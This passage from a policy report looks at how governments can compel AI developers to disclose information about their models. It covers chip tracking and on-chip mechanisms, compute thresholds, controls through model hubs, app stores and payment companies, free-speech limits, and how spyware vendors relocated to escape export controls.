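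Location checks could show whether a chip is where its registered owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so if the response arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure components that could respond to such requests.

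The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. The approved text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose location signals, inspections at the customer's site or other methods. Eastland reported that this bill, too, would be part of the defence package, after only minimal changes.

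The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. But on 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. This requirement makes it difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible.

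Chip tracking has no FLOP threshold because it covers chips, not training runs. It would be most useful for finding foreign companies that own large clusters, including companies with no business in the regulating country. It would reveal little about a pseudonymous developer who rents eight chips for a weekend, since the registry would list only the data centre. The regulator would still have to ask the data centre who its customers were and how much compute they had used.

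### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip could in principle record how its owner uses it and stop working if the owner breaks the rules. Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing compute, seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rated how close each was to practical use. The ratings come from published research, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one. Governments can already use several of the mechanisms, including billing records, electricity meters, inspections and export controls, but these mostly rely on administration, not on new chips.

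On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering. A more secure design, which has no working prototype, would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.

With proof of training, the developer's chips would regularly save snapshots of the model's parameters and a record of the data used. An inspector could then repeat parts of the training and check that the results matched. One weakness of the EU's AI Act is that it relies on developers to estimate their own compute. Proof of training would help by letting an inspector test those estimates.

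Researchers have also designed chips that need a regularly renewed digital licence. A government could refuse to renew the licences for a developer's chips if the developer had not filed a required report. In one design, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal speed. In another, thousands of small security circuits each control an essential part of the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits, at about 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

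Ansari finds that a treaty would need these three mechanisms most, and all of them still require research. One estimate is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then China and others may make more of their own advanced chips, and the governments that now control the supply might not be able to impose the mechanisms.

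Such chips cover no developers today, but they could eventually cover all four kinds of developer abroad, at whatever level of compute a government chose, if the developers used them. Many governments would object to a foreign power being able to switch off their data centres. Some designs would require approval from several governments before a chip could be disabled, but nobody has worked out in detail how those governments would decide.

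### Why fine-tuning falls below any workable threshold

Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute needed to train the original model. The table compares the compute used in earlier examples with two thresholds.

| Activity or threshold | Compute | Compared with GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist fine-tunes a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 13 million times less |
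| Hypothetical pseudonymous person fine-tunes a larger model | 10²¹ FLOP | 21,000 times less |
| One eight-chip server runs for 100 days | Just under 4 × 10²² FLOP | About 500 times less |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 44 times less |
| **Egan and Heim's suggested threshold** | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The same |
| Hypothetical foreign laboratory | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 times more |
| **Executive Order 14110** | 10²⁶ FLOP | Almost 5 times more |

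A government would have to lower the suggested threshold by a factor of 21,000 to identify the pseudonymous person. A rented eight-chip server could perform her 10²¹ FLOP in about two and a half days, at a cost of around $2,000 if each chip costs $4 per hour. Start-ups and university departments routinely spend that much, so providers would have to check thousands of harmless customers to find her. They would have to check customers who spend only a few dollars to catch the hobbyist.

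The checks would also reveal little about what these customers were doing. A provider that sees only billing records can't tell whether someone is removing a model's safeguards or teaching it to write in Welsh. The checks would miss anyone who fine-tunes a small model on their own gaming computer, because they don't use a cloud provider.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss some models that malicious people build or use. They say that monitoring all AI compute would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. Ansari cites the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, who say fine-tuning is too widespread for regulators to track. Compute controls can therefore reach a developer that trains the original model on chips the government can control, but not the people who modify that model.

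### Does dispersed training defeat the thresholds?

Ball doubts that compute thresholds will work for long even for large training runs. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, so legislators have to raise it. Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute, so a higher threshold exempts models as capable as those the law was written for. He notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the original on key tests.

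Decentralised training, which links computers in many places, adds to Ball's doubts. A computing-power threshold works only if somebody can see the whole training run, and each provider might see too little of a dispersed run to know that it was large. Ball also fears that trying to control AI development would drive it out of sight, as prohibition did with drugs. But he thinks a threshold is a reasonable way to make the few largest companies talk to the government.

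Egan and Heim partly address the problem of efficiency by proposing that the government review the threshold regularly and lower it if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute. But a lower threshold also covers more harmless customers, as the fine-tuning example shows, which limits how far the government can usefully lower it.

Egan and Heim respond to the concern about dispersal by noting that developers prefer to train on one tightly connected cluster. Customers who want enough chips for a GPT-4-sized run usually have to reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider already knows a good deal about them. Providers could also compare records with one another. American competition law may restrict this, but the authorities have said that companies can usually share information about cyber threats, and Egan and Heim think a carefully designed scheme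 for sharing customer records could also be allowed.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that dispersed hardware could exceed current thresholds at a cost. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting and registration rules for clusters.

For now, most developers who can afford a run of that size are known companies, and the largest documented decentralised runs remain far smaller, so thresholds still work for the purpose Ball accepts. Dispersed training mainly means that a regulator can't be sure nobody has carried out a large run just because no provider has reported one.

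### Customers' privacy

Companies that rent compute often process trade secrets and personal data on it. Some cloud services are designed so that the provider cannot see what its customers are doing. Any rule that weakened this protection would meet strong resistance, and customers might move to providers in other countries.

Supporters of know-your-customer rules answer that the checks need only identities and billing records, which providers already collect. Providers can learn a little more without opening customers' files. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, it would misclassify about 50 of 1,000 large jobs. That may be acceptable if the provider responds by questioning the customer, but not if it cuts the customer off automatically. The software has also been tested only where customers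 had no reason to mislead it.

Mechanisms inside chips could expose more. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that chips record only a limited set of facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. It also suggests allowing snapshots of the model's parameters. A developer of a closed model might regard the parameters as its most valuable secret, so a regulator would have to show that it could keep the snapshots safe.

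### Doubtful legal authority

A president can introduce know-your-customer rules without waiting for Congress. Egan and Heim suggested relying on a 2021 executive order by President Trump, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their customers to combat cyber attacks. But they thought the president would probably need a new order to cover companies that use their own data centres. The next president can revoke such an order, as happened with Biden's.

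Export law has a different gap. It was written for goods that cross borders, but when a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney says the earlier rules "arguably" did not cover such rentals. The November rule addresses them indirectly, by licensing the supply of chips to the data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate the rentals themselves.

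It is also unclear how far the government can force a company to build monitoring into its products. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and before a court heard the dispute, the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone. Bernabei and colleagues expect chip companies to raise similar objections. A statute would put the government in a stronger position than the FBI was in. The Chip Security Act would be such a statute, but it covers tracking, not metering or remote licences.

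### Foreign cloud providers and chips already sold

A developer who dislikes American rules can look for a computing provider elsewhere. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were large enough for a major training run, and that American companies owned most of them. This gives the United States considerable influence abroad, but strict rules could reduce it by sending customers to foreign competitors. Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt similar rules. As a last resort, the United States could refuse to sell chips to providers who don't comply.

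That threat depends on buyers having no good alternative. In a Townhall opinion article, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues that the new chip bills would encourage buyers to find one. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and says foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He points out that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. American restrictions probably contributed to that increase, but the Chinese government's long-standing support for its chip industry may have contributed too.

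Chips that customers already own are even harder to control. Buyers can resell them, and nobody can add a tamper-proof meter to a finished chip. Software can provide some control, as Nvidia's tracking requirement shows, and the November rule can apply to chips already in a data centre. Old chips also matter less each year for the largest models, which need more and more compute, but they will remain good enough for fine-tuning.

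Other governments have much less power over chips than the United States does. The broadest transparency duties are in EU law, but the US Commerce Department decides who may buy Nvidia's processors. It has no obligation to use that power for the EU's AI Office. The EU could require cloud providers in its market to check their customers. Europe had about a quarter of the world's data centres in 2023, so this would cover many developers. But if a developer trained its model in Texas or Malaysia, the AI Office would need another government's help to cut off its computing power.

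## Can control of distribution make developers disclose?

Fine-tuning a model takes so little computing power that controls on chips don't prevent it. But developers still have to get their models to other people, and most do so through a few well-known businesses. A government could order the intermediaries within its reach to refuse any model whose developer has not published the required documents. Developers would then have to disclose to keep their audience.

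The most important intermediaries are model hubs, websites where developers upload models for others to download. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) compared how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai dealt with unwanted models, and found that these sites were largely unregulated. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Hugging Face probably had fewer.

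### From upload to user

Suppose a pseudonymous developer fine-tunes a model, opens an account on Hugging Face, and uploads the files with a short description. Other users download the model, and some compress it to fit smaller computers and upload their own versions. A cloud company adds the model to the catalogue it runs for customers. An app maker builds it into a phone app, sells the app through Apple and Google, and collects the money through a payment company. A bank buys the app for its staff.

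Each of these businesses could ask for documents before it goes any further.

| Business | What it could require | Who would avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Documents before a model's page becomes public | Developers who share files directly or use a foreign hub |
| Cloud marketplace | Documents before it runs the model for customers | People who run the model on their own computers |
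| App store | Documents for any model inside an app | People who use a website or download the model |
| Payment company | A disclosure rule at every hub or app it serves | Developers and sites that take no payments |
| Business user | Documents before it buys or builds on the model | Private individuals |

The hub is the best place for a check because it deals with the developer directly and can act before copies spread, but it currently requires very little of developers. Gorwa and Veale contrast hubs with suppliers of other technologies that have both peaceful and harmful uses, such as nuclear components and certain chemicals. The riskiest of those usually come from regulated industries, whereas anyone could open an account on a hub and upload a powerful model with almost no restrictions.

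Hubs have the technical means to make access conditional. Hugging Face, for example, lets a developer require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before they download a model. Under a disclosure rule, the same kind of gate would give users information about the developer.

### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

EU law already contains a power to take general-purpose models off the market. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but the article sets no such condition for withdrawal. In principle, the Commission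 could therefore request the withdrawal of a model because its documents are missing, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous, though it would have to justify such a severe step.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request. But the article refers only to providers, not hubs, so the file can stay on the hub if a foreign laboratory ignores the request or the Commission cannot identify the provider.

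Other rules may give officials power over the hub. Gorwa and Veale point to the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, a general law on unsafe products, which lets authorities order takedowns and requires intermediaries to cooperate in reducing harm. But takedowns are meant for serious risks that authorities cannot otherwise eliminate, and a missing training summary would rarely pose such a risk. The takedown power also may not cover a model on its own, because the AI Act regulates models separately from the AI systems built with them.

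The Act makes documentation a condition of staying on the market for some finished systems. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83* covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. If the technical documentation is unavailable, or a provider that needs an authorised representative has none, the national authority sets a deadline for fixing the problem. If the provider misses it, the authority restricts, prohibits, recalls or withdraws the system. A similar rule for general-purpose models, addressed to hubs as well as providers, would be close to what a transparency regulator needs, but the EU has not adopted one.

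### California's rule for hosting sites

California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, addresses hubs by amending the state's AI Transparency Act. From 1 January 2027, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a hosting platform "shall not knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the disclosures the Act requires. A hosting platform is a website or app from which Californians can download a system's source code or model weights, whether or not they pay.

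Here, "disclosures" means labels in the images, audio and video that a system produces, so this is not the rule described above, despite the resemblance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes two kinds. A "manifest" label, which the user can choose to add, tells viewers that AI made the content. A "latent" label is hidden in the file and records the provider, the tool, and the date and time of creation. Neither describes how the developer trained or tested the model. National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the labelling duties do not apply to text, so a hub can go on hosting an undocumented language model without breaking this law.

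It is also unclear whether the ban on hosting covers hobbyists' models. The labelling duty binds only providers whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users, but the ban has no such threshold. A court could read it as covering every image generator on a hub, or only those whose makers had a duty to add labels. The second reading seems more natural because the ban refers to the section on providers' duty, but that reading would exempt almost every model made by an individual.

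The word "knowingly" weakens the rule further. National Law Review says hosting platforms must ensure that every system they offer carries the labels, which is sensible advice but goes beyond the text. A hub that has never examined a model does not know whether it adds labels, so unless courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, the law may give hubs a reason not to examine the models they host.

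The penalty is also small. Violators pay $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but the clause that sets this daily count omits hosting platforms. A provider that broke the rules for a year could therefore owe $1.825 million, while a platform that hosted one unlabelled system for the same year might owe $5,000, unless a court counted each download separately.

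AB 853 still matters for the wider question because it makes a business answerable for hosting a model that someone else built, even if that person lives abroad. A legislature could write a similar law that requires documents instead of labels, which would arguably be easier to apply. A hub has to run an image generator and inspect the output to find out whether it adds hidden labels, but it can quickly see whether a developer has uploaded a training summary. Opponents of AB 853, including the Consumer Technology Association, complained that it required labelling tools that were not yet widely available. That objection would be weaker against a rule that required a document.

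### GPT-4chan and the limits of a hub's judgement

Hubs already remove models on their own initiative. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, released GPT-4chan, a language model he had made by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He then ran a chatbot based on it on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers. A graduate student who tested it with ordinary tweets got racist abuse and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in reply.

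Hugging Face had no content policy that covered such a model. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he disapproved of the experiment but that the model could stay if Kilcher explained its limitations more fully and switched off the features that let people use it without technical skill. Staff later decided to block the model completely.

The episode shows that a hub can act against an individual's model within days, without help from a court or a foreign government. But much depends on the hub's discretion. This hub had no written rule, and it first offered one outcome and then imposed another. Some users objected that a model is only a tool.

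Gorwa and Veale write that a hub might judge such a tool by what the developer intended, by what people have done with the model, or by what they might do with it. Intentions are the easiest to assess, because developers usually describe their models, but a developer who means harm can write a harmless description. Assessing actual or possible misuse takes staff who can follow or predict events outside the platform. Hugging Face's 2023 policy mixes these approaches, banning content "designed" for some purposes and content "used" for others.

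A disclosure rule would spare the hub most of this work, because an employee or a simple program can check that a form is complete without deciding whether the model is dangerous. But the hub can't easily check whether the answers are true. Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, had this problem with its 2023 rule that a human moderator would review images from models of real people. According to Gorwa and Veale, the review seemed to happen only if the uploader had tagged the model as depicting a real person, and people with something to hide had no reason to add the tag.

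### DeepSeek and the app stores

App stores have more experience removing products at a government's request. The best-known AI case began on 28 January 2025, when Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected, where it stored the data and what it had used for training. The next day the app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called this reply completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

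New downloads of the app therefore stopped within two days, but the Garante had to act without the answers it wanted. The order also did not affect R1, the model behind the app's sudden popularity. DeepSeek had published R1's weights on 20 January, and Italians could still download them from a hub. In the same week as the order, Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to the models they offer cloud customers. Both companies have large businesses in Europe, and either could have demanded documents from DeepSeek first if a law had required it.

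Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried a different procedure. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China unlawfully or to withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to examine such notices and decide what to do. Google said it was reviewing the notice.

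Kamp could send her notice quickly because she needed neither DeepSeek's cooperation nor a court order. But Apple and Google did not have to agree with her, which left two private companies to judge a question of European data law. It would be easier for them to judge whether an AI document was missing. It is less certain that a missing document would make an app "illegal content", which the Act defines by reference to other laws. Legislators could remove this doubt by stating that nobody may offer an undocumented model in the EU.

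In both disputes the regulators' complaint was about personal data, and DeepSeek was an identifiable company with a popular product. App stores would have much less influence over someone who publishes only weights and has no app to remove.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Payment companies can put pressure on a hub even when no government asks them to. Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Gorwa and Veale record its staff saying that they had copied their terms of service from standard ones and that "none of us are lawyers". Under criticism, the site banned sexual images of real people in 2023, but it enforced the ban poorly and even let users offer rewards for models of specific people.

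In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content, citing pressure from payment companies. Its card processor withdrew anyway the following month. Civitai then banned all models and images that depicted real people, saying it had to do so to continue talks with other payment firms. The prospect of losing card payments led to this complete ban within weeks, after two years of bad publicity had produced only a rule with many loopholes.

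A government could use the same pressure for disclosure by telling payment companies to serve only hubs that require documents. But this threatens only the hub's income. Most developers give their models away, so they have no card payments to lose. A hub funded by donations or run as a hobby could ignore the threat too. Payment companies also know little about AI and have a strong interest in avoiding trouble, so they may demand far more than the law requires. Civitai's ban, for example, covered respectful portraits as well as abusive ones.

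### Nvidia's plan to buy the largest hub

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that the site hosts more than three million models and that 18 million developers use it. The sale has not gone through, and in November Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* still gave the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date.

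Competition authorities could delay or block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face*, citing two unnamed people, reports that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. A transparency regulator might ask the same question, because if one company supplied both the chips developers train on and the site where they publish, a government that could influence that company could affect most open-weight developers in the world.

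Hugging Face is based in New York and has a large presence in Europe, so American and European regulators can already reach it. Nvidia's purchase would mainly mean that Hugging Face's owner had more to lose, since a fine of 1% of turnover would be much larger for Nvidia than for a start-up. But Nvidia could also afford a long legal fight, and it has a commercial reason to resist because open models create demand for its chips. In September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would continue to support open models "from every model builder". TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* quotes a warning in Nvidia's filing to investors that government restrictions may harm the Hugging Face platform.

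### Acting through business users

A government can also regulate businesses in its own country that use AI. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, divide countries into "developer states", mainly the United States and China, and "deployer states", where businesses adapt and use models that others have built. They argue that deployer states have more power than they seem to. A hospital in Lisbon or an insurer in Nairobi has an address, a licence and local assets, so its government can inspect and fine it without help from abroad.

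Hacker and colleagues also expect many companies of different sizes to build applications on a few large models. With no dominant firm among them, regulators would face less organised resistance, and companies that follow the rules would have a reason to report competitors that don't. These companies would also want the models' developers to face regulation, because they would get better-tested products and could share the liability when something goes wrong.

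A law could require a bank to document any AI system it uses to decide on loans. The bank would then need to ask the developer what the underlying model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. If the developer didn't answer, the bank would choose another model, and the developer would lose a customer. The regulator would not have to contact the developer. A government can also do this as a customer, by buying only documented AI for its own offices.

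MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* notes that California's new disclosure duties may give business users insight into developers' tools and safety practices. Once some developers publish these disclosures, a buyer can more reasonably ask the others why they have not.

This route suits foreign laboratories better than the others, because a company that ignores fines may still want customers. But Hacker and colleagues concede that regulating the developers of the big models remains much harder than regulating local businesses. If every strong model is poorly documented, a bank that refuses them all has to go without one, and its government may prefer to relax the rule. A business can also download an open-weight model, test it and document the results, which may satisfy its regulator without the developer disclosing anything.

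Duties on business users have no effect on people who are not running a business. Someone who generates abusive images at home, or uses a model to write malware, does not keep compliance records. A hobbyist who fine-tunes models for other hobbyists has no business customers to lose.

### Copies survive removal

All these controls weaken once people have downloaded a model. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, software that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it after an outcry. Others reverse-engineered it and posted versions on GitHub, which removed them. Gorwa and Veale found several copies on GitHub in the autumn of 2023, although the site's rules appeared to prohibit them.

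Announcing a stricter rule can lead users to copy the models it covers. When Civitai began removing models of celebrities in 2023, one user wrote that they had spent an hour downloading every such model they had liked. After Civitai banned these models completely in 2025, the news site 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, which had more permissive rules.

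Developers can also do without hubs. In March 2023 someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. No central server holds the file, so there is nobody to send a takedown notice to. The French company Mistral has used BitTorrent to release its models. Developers can also turn to Chinese hubs such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which would enforce a European disclosure rule only if Beijing or Alibaba wanted it to.

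Removal still has some use. Most people look for models on the main sites, so a model available only through a file-sharing link will have fewer users and fewer people improving it. That may be enough for a regulator trying to reduce harm. It helps a transparency regulator less, because once a hub has deleted a model, the developer has already suffered the penalty and may see no reason to publish a training summary. The regulator may also find it harder to track the model.

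A hub therefore has much more influence if it asks for documents before it publishes a model, when the developer most wants an audience. Removal could have a similar effect if the hub promised to restore the model as soon as the documents arrived. Delangue's first offer to Kilcher had this form. Both approaches work only on developers who care about being on the hub, such as the many hobbyists who want recognition and start-ups that need users. They don't work on a criminal who distributes a model to a few associates.

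### Is a model speech?

In the United States, where Hugging Face and GitHub are based, a rule that keeps undocumented models off the internet would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The challengers would start with *Bernstein v. United States*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him by two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech before publication, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion without prompt review by a court.

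The *Bernstein* ruling is weaker than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew it later that year to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before they could decide. Another appeals court did hold in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech. But the *Bernstein* majority relied on the fact that people can read source code, and nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. Researchers do communicate by publishing weights, so the argument for protection has some basis, but a court would have to go further than *Bernstein* did to accept it.

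The litigation over 3D-printed guns is a closer comparison, because the files matter mainly for what a machine can do with them. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, to take down its designs for a plastic pistol, which people had already downloaded about 100,000 times. The company sued, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the government's restrictions while the case continued, giving great weight to national security and leaving the free speech question undecided. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states then sued to stop it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether such files are protected speech.

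Supporters of disclosure can reply that the government wanted Bernstein to get permission and wanted the gun files removed, whereas a disclosure rule lets anyone publish if they supply the required facts. Following the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements, American courts have allowed governments to require businesses to make factual, uncontroversial statements about what they sell. It is doubtful whether this reasoning covers a hobbyist who sells nothing. And if the hub must block a model until the documents arrive, the rule still restrains publication in advance.

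Judging by *Bernstein*, a rule would have a better chance if it set a fixed list of documents, gave the hub a short deadline to check them, allowed a quick appeal, and gave no official the power to reject a model because of what it might express. Such a rule would be less useful against dangerous models, but banning them is not the purpose of a transparency duty.

A hub may also adopt the rule voluntarily. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so nobody could sue Hugging Face under it for requiring a training summary. Officials would have to be careful about how they encouraged this, because the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that a state official may not coerce companies into cutting ties with a group to punish its speech. An official who privately warned payment companies about a hub might be accused of the same kind of coercion.

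A hub that enforces one government's disclosure rule will find it harder to refuse the next government's demand, which may concern satire. In August 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that could make Xi Jinping, China's leader, appear to sing, on the stated ground that a component's licence prohibited political use. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had complained, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether a government was behind the complaint. In 2021 GitHub received a similar demand from a Beijing industry association and apparently did not remove all the listed projects worldwide.

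### Anonymous developers

A disclosure rule could also endanger people with good reasons to hide their names, such as a researcher who publishes a tool for evading censorship. American law gives anonymous authors some protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But American law already requires developers to identify themselves if they object when a copyright owner gets their project removed from GitHub. Gorwa and Veale suspect that some developers would rather lose the project than give their names.

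However, a developer can disclose most of the information a regulator wants under a pseudonym, including which model she started from, what data she added and what tests she ran. A hub could publish these answers under her username without asking who she is. If she lied, it could delete the model and close the account, although she could open another in minutes.

A stricter version would have the hub verify her identity and keep it confidential unless a court ordered its release. That would make false statements riskier and help the regulator identify pseudonymous developers, which is where enforcement against them usually fails. It would also create a list of names that hackers and hostile governments would want. The first version seems better for an ordinary fine-tuned model, but the stricter one is easier to justify for highly capable models whose developers have removed the safeguards.

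### Would hubs shut out hobbyists?

A company that can be punished for hosting the wrong model may host fewer models. GitHub removed youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos, in October 2020 after the American record industry claimed that it broke copyright law. It restored the program only after a public outcry and legal advice that the claim was wrong, and then set up a $1 million fund to defend other developers. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, can pay for lawyers. Few other hubs have such an owner, and a small one might stop accepting uploads from individuals.

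If an employee spent ten minutes checking each of Hugging Face's three million models, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working full-time for a year. Software could do much of it, but some developers would make mistakes in the form and need help, and volunteers might give up. Many of them owe no documents under EU law, so the hub would be imposing a duty that legislators had chosen not to impose.

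A narrower rule would avoid most of these drawbacks. The hub could ask everyone for a few lines about the original model and any new data, and require full documents only for the 10,000 most-downloaded models. Checking those at ten minutes per model would take one person less than a working year. Hobbyists whose models attract a few dozen downloads would have little extra to do. But a model would reach the list only after thousands of people had copied it, when the threat of removing it from the hub would put less pressure on its developer. The hub could reduce the delay by also requiring full documents at upload for anything built on the most capable open-weight models, though this would work only if developers admitted which model they started from.

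## Can governments acting together close the gaps between jurisdictions?

Cloud providers, model hubs and app stores are subject to some government's laws, but a developer who dislikes one country's rules can often find a supplier abroad. If enough governments adopted the same rules and helped one another enforce them, developers would have fewer places to avoid them. The spyware trade shows what can happen when governments don't coordinate well.

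### How spyware companies got around export controls

Spyware gives its user secret remote access to someone else's phone or computer, and its main buyers are governments. Forty-two countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which since 1996 has kept a common list of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export its members should control. The list isn't legally binding, but members usually write it into their own law. They added "intrusion software" to the list in 2013.

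Export controls depend on where the seller exports from. If one country restricts a company's exports, the company can open a subsidiary in another and sell from there, and the first country can no longer supervise those sales. The Israeli vendor QuaDream did this to keep selling in Europe, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026).

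The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mapped this market in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*. Using information from 1992 to 2023, it traced the connections between 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries. They included 49 vendors, 36 subsidiaries, 32 holding companies and 95 investors. The researchers found that vendors regularly changed their names and moved between jurisdictions, that the same people founded one vendor after another, and that much of the money came from abroad. A second edition, also called *Mythical Beasts*, checked which of the 435 were still operating in 2024 and added new ones.

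Vendors are harder to hold responsible when they change names and countries. The Atlantic Council's *404 Accountability Not Found* (2025) lists these changes among the main obstacles for victims who sue. When the United States restricted trade with the makers of the Predator spyware in 2023, it had to name four companies, including one in Ireland and one in North Macedonia.

The data show where companies were set up and who owned them, but not always why. A vendor might open a foreign subsidiary to save tax or to be near its customers. The researchers also call their sample incomplete, and the vendors they missed may be the ones that hide best. But the market was concentrated in Israel, Italy and India, which suggests that many vendors had reasons to stay where they were. The study is therefore good evidence that vendors relocate to avoid controls, but weaker evidence of how much of the trade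 would have stopped if they had been unable to move.

Common rules also fail if members don't enforce them. EU countries share a regulation on exporting sensitive technology, but a committee of the European Parliament found that the Greek government had helped the makers of the Predator spyware export it. Predator reached a Sudanese militia accused of war crimes.

### What an AI developer would have to move

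A large AI laboratory can't easily move its staff and data centres, but it can rent computing power elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers could use data centres in other jurisdictions to avoid checks based on the location of chips. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, compares laboratories with banks, which accept supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move, spread its work across several countries or publish its model's weights, but Koonin gives no example of one that has moved for this reason.

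A company might want to relocate to a country with no transparency law, but an individual who already lives there doesn't need to move. She can give a model away by uploading it from home, whereas a spyware vendor has to find government customers and negotiate contracts with them.

An export control may stop applying when the seller moves, but a developer with a model on the EU market keeps its legal duties under the AI Act wherever it moves. Those duties do become harder to enforce.

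A 2026 Atlantic Council article argues that American policy on AI is repeating the mistakes made with spyware. It cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parents as likely to have ties to the Chinese military, but the restrictions did not extend to their subsidiaries. The subsidiaries were buying access to models rather than avoiding disclosure, but a developer could use the same structure to release a model through a foreign subsidiary that owns nothing. The article recommends tracking owners and senior staff as well as company names, and working with allies.

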